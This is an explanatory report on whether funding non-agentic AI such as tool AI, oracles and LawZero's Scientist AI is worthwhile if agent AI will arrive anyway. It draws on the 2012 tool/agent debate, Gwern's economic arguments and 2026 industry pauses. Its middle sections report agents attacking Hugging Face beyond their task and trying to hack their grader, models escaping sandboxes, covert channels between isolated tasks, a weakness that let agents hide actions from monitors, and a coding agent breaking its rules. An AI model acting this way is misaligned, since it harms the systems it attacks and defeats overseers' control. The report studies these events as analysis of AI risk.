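# Is it worth funding alternatives to agent AI if agent AI will arrive anyway?

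## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do without a person. Some answer a question, make a prediction or recommend a course of action, and a person then decides what to do. Others, which researchers call agents, pursue a goal by acting themselves, for example by sending a message, placing an order or changing code. Several researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI consider agents more dangerous, because an agent with a mistaken goal acts on it directly. Some of them have therefore proposed work on powerful systems that never act.

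Suppose a foundation that wants to reduce the risk from AI has one grant left this year. An applicant asks for the money to develop an AI that only answers questions. An adviser objects that agents are coming anyway, because companies and governments want them and no foundation can stop everybody from building them. The adviser thinks the safer kind of AI would exist alongside the dangerous kind, and would rather pay people to make agents safe.

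The objection rests on two common economic ideas. The opportunity cost of the grant is the risk reduction that the money and people would have achieved in their best other use. It can be far larger than the grant itself. If the applicant's researchers would otherwise have found a way to catch misbehaving agents, the opportunity cost is the loss of that discovery. The counterfactual effect of the grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A grant to a laboratory that another donor was about to fund has almost no counterfactual effect, however good the laboratory is. The adviser thinks that the grant would change nothing that matters and would use up money that could have changed something. Both judgements assume that agent AI will be built whatever a safety organisation does, an assumption this report calls the premise.

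### Tools, agents and oracles

The standard definitions of tool and agent AI come from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), an essay about a charity. The essay describes a tool and an agent as programs that have the same first instruction but differ in the second.

| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction | Work out which action A scores highest on some measure P, given a fixed body of data D | The same calculation |
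| Second instruction | Show A to a person, with its likely consequences and the other actions that score well | Carry out A |

His example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting the driver onto a particular road, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anybody. The same software can often run as a tool or as an agent. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on air, but its operators could have had it display a list of its best candidates with their scores instead.

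From here on, agent AI means a system that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself, with little or no human approval of each step. Tool AI means a system that works out and displays information or options and leaves every action to a person. The border is less sharp than the table suggests. Karnofsky held the data D fixed, so a tool that needed more information would have to recommend collecting it and explain why. But he also expected people to let the system gather data with less and less review once they had seen that a given step worked as intended. As its owners remove reviews, a tool gradually becomes an agent.

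An oracle is a system that can only answer questions. It may or may not have goals of its own, and that difference mattered to Karnofsky. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents locked in a box or systems carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no desires. Other writers have not kept the terms separate. A LessWrong author who signs as Steve later treated tool AI as an oracle that does not improve itself. In this report, non-agentic AI means tools, oracles and predictors designed not to pursue goals in the world.

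### A dispute about a donation

Holden Karnofsky was Co-Executive Director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and advises donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karnofsky used "AGI" to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The Institute expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, a numerical score of how good each outcome is. It therefore wanted to develop "Friendliness theory", a way of making sure the score matched what humans want.

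The idea of a tool developed a year before the essay, in a phone call on 10 May 2011 and in emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript. Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its makers could have it only report the results. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, thought such a system would be unstable because someone could simply connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. He imagined a program that repeatedly queries the system for the best data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive anybody's car unless the owner hooks it up, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

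Tallinn had found the weak point in Karnofsky's case for tools. The case depends on the two instructions being separate in the code, so that a programmer can leave out the instruction to act, but the same separation lets the next programmer put it back. A tool's safety therefore depends a good deal on who has it. Karnofsky partly agreed, since he worried more about a person using such a system to take control of the world than about the system being connected to some absurd goal.

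The call was also about where money should go. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky replied with an opportunity-cost argument, saying that people who understand a bomb too poorly to help should put their energy into something else, especially when other important problems are waiting. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and worried that the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. If so, a grant could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

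In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He raised three objections to the Institute's reasoning, and tool AI was the second. The first was that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could have tested the theory beforehand. The third was that the Institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking irrelevant or nearly so.

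Of the three objections, only the tool objection offered an alternative to agents. Practically all software ran as a tool, or could, and he saw no reason for AGI to be an exception. The Institute never discussed the possibility in the material he had read, and it kept working on agents. He thought its work was far more likely to have no effect on the risk of human extinction than to change it, but he concluded that if it did have an effect, it would increase the risk.

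The tool AI objection was one of several reasons Karnofsky gave for not donating to the Institute. He also criticized its weak public arguments, few impressive endorsements and reluctance to submit to outside tests. In 2009 the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080. He rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes are so high. For donors determined to give to this cause, he recommended a donor-advised fund, which holds money for charity until the donor names a recipient. So the alternative in 2012 was to set the money aside, which didn't require anyone to identify a better project first.

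He anticipated the argument that agents are inevitable, which he called the "race for power". Some people had told him that developers would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. Even if that were so, he wrote, the conclusion would not favour the Institute. Conventional wisdom says that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure of it. A programmer who does so anyway, out of greed and haste, is already ignoring safety advice and would ignore Friendliness theory too, since applying it would slow the project down. The right remedy, he argued, would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

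This is a good reply if the developer is reckless, because theory and tools are then equally useless, and the inevitability of agents gives a donor no reason to prefer the theory. But a developer may build agents simply because customers pay for work that nobody has to supervise, and still want the agents to be safe. That developer would adopt a safety method that was cheap enough, so research on agent safety could be useful. Karnofsky's remedy is also in tension with the premise that agents will arrive anyway. Security measures are worth funding only if they can stop at least some launches, and if they can, some people do have influence over the arrival of agents.

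### The Institute's defenders reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, answered the point about tools. He thought tools were more dangerous than they sound in plain English, but he mainly argued that building a safe planning oracle would take mostly the same people as building a safe agent. Both projects need people who can look at a mathematical design and foresee how it will behave in the real world. For instance, somebody has to work out how either machine would identify its human user inside its model of the world. Leaving out self-modification would remove only one part of the work. So even a donor who preferred tools had no reason to think the Institute's past and planned work was wasted.

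If the skills transfer, the opportunity cost to a funder is lower than it looks, because money spent on the wrong design still trains people for the right one. Yudkowsky used this point to defend a group that worked mainly on agents, but it also applies to funding research on oracles, which would train people who could later work on the safety of agents. In 2012, both men could judge how far the skills transfer only from their own sense of how such systems would work.

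Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, defended it as a place to donate. He conceded many of the complaints about its management and listed what he had changed. He maintained that it could reduce several kinds of risk more cheaply than other groups could, and that reforming it would be easier than starting afresh because it already had donors, attention and experience. He stated the premise of the question when he argued that even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had avoided the mistake of thinking tools alone would solve the problem. Karnofsky had proposed using a tool to help design a safe agent, and Muehlhauser accepted that a Friendly AI team might do that if it found a safe way.

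The replies did not change Karnofsky's mind. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that some of them amounted to saying the Institute deserved support even if tools were the better approach. He thought this only raised the standard the Institute had to meet, because the broader an organisation's mission, the harder it is for a donor to check whether it is succeeding, and the more impressive its people have to be. He also argued that if AGI came out of ordinary software development, its safety would depend mostly on the developers' competence and care, so he could not see what an outside team of specialists would add.

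### The argument from inevitability

A reader in the same discussion, who claimed no expertise, put the premise most bluntly. As this reader understood it, the Institute had nothing against tools but thought it extremely unlikely that anybody could stop everyone else from building an agent. In the reader's view, what the Institute advocated was therefore irrelevant in practice, because there was a real chance that someone would eventually use the worst possible design. The reader compared it to hoping that countries would settle their disputes with remote-controlled robots, when sooner or later one of them would decide that a giant bomb was quicker.

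Applied to the foundation and its one grant, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. For some purposes an agent will serve its builder faster or more cheaply than a tool.
2. Somebody with the necessary skill will see this and build the agent, whatever anyone else recommends.
3. No safety organisation can stop every such person, so agent AI will arrive. This is the premise.
4. *Unstated:* an alternative to agent AI is useful only if it prevents agent AI.
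5. Research on alternatives therefore does nothing to reduce the risk, and the foundation should spend its money on preparing for agents.

The reader claims less than the third step requires. A real chance that someone will build the worst possible agent "some day" is a reason to prepare for it, but that doesn't make it certain or tell us when it will happen. A foundation might reasonably care whether the agent arrives in five years or thirty, and whether one group builds it or a thousand do.

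The fourth step matters more, because without it the conclusion fails even if agents are certain to arrive. Fire doors are useful even though they don't prevent fires. Karnofsky had already said he expected a powerful tool to help researchers think through the design of a safe agent and test a proposed utility function by experiment before anyone built it into one. This work would be worth little if agents were not coming.

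The reader did not apply the fourth step consistently either. In the same comment, the reader wrote that humanity would be defenceless unless a sufficiently advanced Friendly AI was already in place to counter the dangerous one. The reader therefore valued Friendly AI for what it would do once the danger existed. The fifth step would follow from this only if a system that never acts could not contribute to such a defence, and the reader did not argue for that.

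Two other objections from the same readers do not depend on the fourth step, and a funder should take them more seriously. One reader said that as research on tools accumulates, agents become easier to build, and a few people will always be rash enough to try. If this is right, a grant for tool AI could increase the risk. Another asked when anyone would start on the problems specific to agents if all the effort went into passive systems. This objection applies even if tools are useful, as long as work on agents is more useful.

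### What became of the argument

Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted the premise but drew a different conclusion from it in the first large survey of the field, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013). The survey, a technical report of the renamed Institute, collected the proposals made up to then. The journal version (2015) has a section on oracles, which they define as AGIs that do nothing but answer questions. They call Karnofsky's proposal a "tool-Oracle", a system meant to be just a calculator, with humans making the final decisions.

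Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that oracles would stay oracles for long. Owners would be tempted to let them act on their own, and competition would add strong pressure to do so wherever speed matters, as in finance and war. They also cited another author's argument that a dying person, or the losing side in a war, might rationally release a dangerous system, since even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Yet they named oracle AI among the most promising proposals for the medium term, along with regulation, confining AGIs, merging humans with machines, and deliberately building weaknesses into an AGI's motivation. They evidently thought a design could be worth pursuing even if it would not last forever or be the only one in the world.

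One claim they attributed to Karnofsky would even satisfy the fourth step. By their account, he thought the first team to create a tool-oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent the creation of other AGIs. The alternative would then stop agents because its owners used it to do so. This is also alarming, since one team would hold power over everyone else, which is close to what Karnofsky had told Tallinn he feared.

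By 2016, Karnofsky was a grantmaker at the Open Philanthropy Project and had changed his mind about much of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once wondered why so few experts worried about AI that pursues the wrong goals. He had guessed that they had strong reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After getting to know people in the field, he came to think that the subject had no established experts. He went from being sceptical about funding work on AI risk to advocating it, and the Open Philanthropy Project took up such work partly because of this change.

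He went into more detail about tools in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had not seen AI researchers use the tool argument when they criticised the case for concern, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all. He also thought it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In 2012 he had counted on being able to see how a program reaches its results, but modern learning methods made this extremely hard. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not rule it out.

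In 2016, Karnofsky feared that nobody would manage to build a powerful tool. The doubt in the numbered argument is different: even if somebody built one, it would not help, because agents will arrive anyway. A funder has to treat the two doubts separately, because evidence that agents are coming does not show that tools are impossible.

His change of view also alters what a grant could achieve. In 2012 he thought that software developers produce tools by default. Had he been right, a charity that funded tool AI would mostly have paid for something the market was going to supply, and nobody in the dispute was asking for money to build one. If agents are easier to build, the market may never supply a powerful tool. A grant could then determine whether one gets built, although it would also be more likely to fail. People are now seeking such grants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic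 Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit.

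## Is it true that agent AI will arrive regardless?

The premise behind the adviser's objection can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for a funder.

| Reading | What it claims | How it stands in December 2026 | Grants it would make pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some agents will exist | Already true | Those that succeed only if nobody ever builds an agent |
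| Danger | Somebody will build agents able to cause a catastrophe | A forecast | Those that succeed only if nobody ever builds a dangerous agent |
| Futility | Nothing a funder does changes when agents come, how many there are, who builds them or how safe they are | Wrong about safety, uncertain about the rest | All of them, including grants to make agents safe |

Only the futility reading would justify refusing every grant for alternatives, but it would also rule out the agent safety research that the adviser wants to fund instead. That research is worth funding only if money can change how safe agents are, so an adviser who recommends it has already given up part of the futility reading. The adviser could still make the narrower claim that money can change how agents behave but not when they arrive, how many there are or who builds them. That might be true, but it leaves open whether a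 system that never acts could also help make agents behave better.

### Agents in 2026

The existence reading needs little argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way. Three years later, he wanted the industry to slow down, both because of how agents were behaving and because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

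In July 2026 a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then reviewed what its models had been doing and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

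Ordinary programmers use agents too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, describes its writer's daily use of coding agents under a file of rules. One agent ignored a rule written in capitals and twice sent code to a shared repository. This is trivial compared with the Hugging Face case, but agents and their rule-breaking are evidently now part of everyday software work.

Evidence about money is less direct. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, the largest initial public offering in history. Investors clearly expect its models to earn a great deal. But Anthropic sells systems that answer questions as well as agents, so the sum doesn't show how much customers pay for agents. To measure the gain from autonomy, somebody would have to give the same model the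 same tasks twice, once with a person approving every step and once without, and compare the cost, time and errors. Counting the firms that have adopted agents wouldn't measure that gain either, because a firm can buy an agent and still have an employee check everything it does.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern gives economic reasons to expect agents to outcompete tool AIs. Agents should work better because no person slows them down, and learn better because they can choose what to learn from.

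The argument about use relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only one part gets faster. Suppose a person takes up a share *h* of the time that each decision needs, and the machine takes up the rest. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. A rival with no supervisor has no such limit.

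The temptation to remove the person from a process grows as the machine improves. Suppose the machine and the person each need 60 seconds. Removing the person cuts the total time from 120 seconds to 60, which doubles the speed. If the machine becomes ten times faster and needs only 6 seconds, removing the person cuts the total from 66 seconds to 6. That makes the process eleven times as fast, even though the person works at the same speed as before.

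A person can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. In the late 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and had the program check for blunders. Later the players left most of the moves to the program and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Players now mostly prepare the openings.

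But Amdahl's law also means that agents save little time when other steps are slow. Medical researchers may use a program to rank chemical compounds and then spend years testing the best ones in patients. If reading and approving the list takes 1 per cent of the total time, an agent that skips this step makes the process about 1 per cent faster. The argument therefore implies strong pressure towards agents in trading and much of warfare, where every second counts, and much weaker pressure where clinical trials, building work or courts set the pace.

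A less familiar argument is that agents can learn from fewer examples because they choose which data to collect. A program that has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range, needs on the order of a thousand results if the temperatures are chosen at random. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The Go program AlphaGo is a practical example. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game contained.

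Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can always choose to only communicate, and then it is a tool. It can therefore match the tool where acting doesn't help and do better where it does.

The weak point in Gwern's argument is its broad use of the word "action", which covers a network's choice of which part of an image to look at, how long to compute and which example to study next. None of these requires the system to send a message or spend money. AlphaGo's moves affected nothing outside the game. Most of the evidence about learning therefore supports building systems that choose their own data and computation, but it doesn't show that they also need to act in the world without a person's approval.

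Today's models also fit the argument only in part. They acquire their basic abilities in pretraining, when they learn from a fixed collection of data. UA.News describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model. Pretraining closely resembles the passive learning that Gwern, citing mostly pre-2020 research, expected to fall behind. Developers do then add reinforcement learning, so he was right that they would want both, but passive learning has taken models much further than his argument would suggest.

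The proof compares the best possible performance and leaves out the buyer's losses from mistakes. An agent may act even when it could refrain, as happened in Hugging Face's case. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. His reading list includes a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

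Gwern writes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though the pressure to adopt them will always be there. His argument supports the existence reading well and makes the danger reading more plausible. It doesn't support the futility reading, because a funder can try to influence regulation and fear of disaster.

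### Will somebody build a catastrophic agent?

In September 2026 Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, based on an incident in which, as he acknowledged, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. It also depends on the agents being more capable than those of July and about as badly misaligned, meaning that their aims would differ as much from what their makers wanted. A developer could build more capable agents without making them as misaligned.

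Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, also expects trouble sooner than he did before the summer. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he explains that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals for this reason. But he rejects the idea that nothing can be done. "We still have agency," he says, and governments in a democracy can act.

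The best reason to believe the danger reading is that there are many developers. According to Amodei's latest essay, as reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If one company decides not to build a system, another will soon be able to build it. Muehlhauser made the same point in 2012 with his example of six careful teams and a seventh.

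His point is easy to put into numbers. If each of *n* teams independently has a probability *q* of building a catastrophic agent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 10 per cent, the chance that agent AI arrives is 52 per cent with seven teams and 88 per cent with twenty. Persuading one of the seven teams to stop hardly helps, since it only lowers the chance to 47 per cent.

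However, real teams are not independent, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool and may have to obey the same laws. A change that lowers *q* from 10 to 2 per cent for every team reduces the chance to 13 per cent with seven teams and to 33 per cent with twenty. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why a safety method that every developer can adopt, or a law that binds them all, is worth much more to a funder than the good behaviour of one developer. They also show why even a good method might not be enough if the number of teams keeps growing.

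### The pauses of 2026

If competition made it impossible to slow down, no leading developer would have stopped training in 2026. Two of them did.

OpenAI twice paused frontier training, the training of its most advanced models. The first pause came in August, when it moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By OpenAI's account, the largest paused run went ahead on 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and ways to communicate between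 tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October.

Anthropic acted without an incident of its own to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of its next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company wanted to improve alignment and protect its models better against theft, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if there was too little progress by January, and that the company also held back the general release of some advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one.

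These delays are much shorter than the time Amodei has asked for. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", also the name of an open letter linked in his essay. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continue in the meantime. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the company presents its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

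Faster progress could soon cancel out a delay of this size. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks, resume at the new speed, and be back on last year's schedule after six more weeks.

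Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause took place. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new models on 22 September and 9 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, and the prospectus makes the delay more credible than the essay alone would. It also suggests that a company about to sell shares could tolerate the delay.

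In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It therefore proposes shared standards, including limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. But it also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

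In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first has much to do with feasibility. The other two are reasons for not wanting a pause, even if one were possible. In the newsletter article *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show how much of the supposed inevitability comes from choosing not to stop.

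Agreements between the companies are still weak. In September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei notes that it advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with the access of an employee. But NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has now proposed a law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

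The pauses prove that developers can change when they train an agent, at least by weeks, but not that a funder can, because escapes and break-ins prompted OpenAI's decisions. A smaller event in October is better evidence of what funders can influence. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, although they had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI's account is correct, the two groups helped a leading developer monitor its agents better, which refutes the futility reading's claim that nothing such organisations do affects how safe agents are.

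### Technologies that people have held back

People have restrained profitable technologies before. A company with a promising drug could earn money from it at once, but most countries require years of trials before the drug can be sold. Aircraft makers also need approval before their planes can carry passengers. According to Diario TI, Amodei uses both industries as models for compulsory AI rules. The drug and aircraft rules didn't stop either technology from arriving, but they changed when products reached the public, who could sell them and how safe they were, which nobody can do on the futility reading.

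Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the following February at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. This resembles the pauses at OpenAI, where work stopped for a time and resumed under tighter containment. But the biologists had few commercial rivals.

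Bengio prefers the example of the pandemic, when countries acted and coordinated without waiting a decade for an international agreement. The pandemic shows that governments can move fast, but people could see the illness around them, whereas he admits that the danger from AI is "not yet in front of us".

AI is harder to restrain than a medicine. A drug does little harm before anybody takes it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Rules that apply only at the point of sale would not have covered them, which is why Amodei's proposed law also applies to training and use inside a company. Bengio warns that somebody can also steal a model or copy the method behind it. Armies, too, have a strong motive to develop AI agents. Gwern notes that American officials long promised to keep a person in charge of armed drones, but that by 2019 the Pentagon was discussing in its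 papers autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

The history of other technologies therefore suggests that people can restrain some profitable ones. It gives less reason to expect restraint to last when rival states want the technology for war, or to cover every laboratory able to build it.

### Can belief in the premise make it true?

A developer that is sure its rivals will build agents has a reason to hurry, and its hurry gives the rivals the same reason. Whether this belief can bring agents about depends on what each developer would do if it could trust the others not to build them. To see this in a simple game, suppose a developer values the possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

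| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 2 | 1 |

If the developer thinks that the rival will race with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Waiting is better when *p* is below one half, and racing is better when it is above. If the rival has the same preferences, both will wait if each thinks the other will probably wait, and both will race if each thinks the other will probably race. In this game, developers can therefore bring about agent AI by believing that it will arrive regardless.

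If the value of racing against a rival who waits rises from 2 to 4, because the winner would take the whole market, then racing is better whatever the rival does. A developer's belief about what the rival will do no longer matters, and only a rule that changes the payoffs can keep the developers from racing.

OpenAI's request for shared standards suggests that it sees itself in the first game, as a company that would be more cautious if it knew that others were. Anthropic's June pledge suggests the same, since according to Tech Trenches the company promised to slow down only if every rival did too. Such statements are easy to make, though, and a company in the second game would have good reason to say the same in public. The delays are better evidence because the companies had to give something up. But the delays were short, so we can't infer from them what a company would do if waiting meant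 losing its lead.

Companies can copy each other's racing as well as each other's restraint. thezvi argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, induces other companies to race too. Amodei replies in effect that companies also copy good practices. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Both can be right, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, and the two also keep trying to overtake each other.

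Funders have much less influence on the race than developers do. One company raised $81.3 billion in a single sale of shares, and agents would exist today even if every foundation had funded tools for the past decade. The existence reading stays true whatever funders believe. But funders can make the futility reading look true in one respect. If they all decline to fund alternatives because agents are coming, nobody learns whether a powerful non-agentic system is possible, and a cautious developer or government that wanted one has nothing to adopt. An adviser could later cite the lack of alternatives as proof that there was never any choice.

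The belief that agent AI will arrive regardless probably matters most among legislators. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to every frontier developer in the United States, including those that would never volunteer for it. If Congress decides that nobody can slow AI down and doesn't require the waiting period, each company will have to keep guessing what its rivals are doing.

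## What alternatives to agent AI can be funded, and how do they work?

The alternatives to agent AI that funders can support differ in what developers train them to do, what they output and who acts on the output. The most ambitious is Scientist AI, a general system for estimating what is true, which LawZero is still building. At the other extreme are models that predict protein shapes, and biologists already use these in their daily work.

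### Scientist AI

Developers usually make a chatbot by training a model to predict the next word of human text and then rewarding it for answers that people like. Bengio's group sees a danger in both steps. People often write to persuade or deceive, so a model that imitates their text can learn to do the same, and rewards for approval then encourage flattery. According to LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a system trained this way can acquire goals that nobody asked for and that may not show in its answers.

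LawZero wants to train a system to explain human text instead of imitating it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each a set of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question with some context and returns the probability that a given answer is true, and a person decides what to do with that probability. The inference machine stores nothing between questions, so the same question with the same context always gets the same probability.

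In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the system returns a probability of 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but they are for which word is likely to come next. It can give a popular falsehood a high probability because many people have written it.

Bengio and his co-authors separate theories from answers because a theory is often much shorter than the work of applying it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are brief, but using them to predict how a molecule will behave can take enormous amounts of computing. Once the world model has found a good short theory, it can generate as many invented cases for training the inference machine as computing power allows. The group therefore expects Scientist AI to need less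 real data than a language model does. The best evidence for this comes from games, where programmers supply the rules. The group concedes that the approach has generally done less well where a program has to learn the rules, as Scientist AI would.

### Keeping several theories at once

Most data fit more than one theory. Ordinary training can settle on one of them and then give confident answers that depend on it. Scientist AI is supposed to keep every plausible theory and give each a weight:

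weight of theory *T* ∝ P(data | *T*) × P(*T*)

The first factor measures how well the theory fits the data. The second is its prior probability, which halves for every extra bit that somebody needs to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely, but it can still win by fitting the data much better. To answer a question, the system takes the answer that each theory implies and averages them by weight:

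P(answer | question) = sum over all *T* of P(answer | question, *T*) × weight of *T*

where the weights add up to one.

Suppose two theories about a new chemical explain the data equally well. One implies a 90 per cent chance that releasing it will poison a river, and the other implies no risk at all. A system that had settled on the second theory would report that the chemical is safe. A system that gave both theories equal weight would report a 45 per cent chance of poisoning, which would make most people stop and run more tests.

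No computer can list every possible theory, so developers have to approximate the average. Bengio's group proposes using generative flow networks, which are neural networks trained to produce candidates in proportion to their scores instead of finding the single best one. Researchers have used them to generate causal theories with roughly the right weights, but only for short theories in particular fields, and with networks much smaller than those of frontier models.

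The approximation can also miss a good theory altogether. The 2025 paper compares training to a blind person searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They can reason from the mountains they have already climbed, but they can never be sure they have found them all. The group would start the system with all existing scientific theories, so that it at least considers those. A theory that neither people nor the system has found would still get no weight, and the resulting average would not show that it is missing.

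More computing should bring the numbers closer to the correct average, and error estimates can show roughly how far off they still are. A careful operator could then assume that an action's risk is at the upper end of the estimated range. But more computing cannot replace missing data. If nobody has tested a chemical on fish, the correct answer to a question about its effects on fish may be very uncertain.

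### What people say and what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turns these ideas into a mathematical design. Its Predictor assigns probabilities, and a second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for the evidence.

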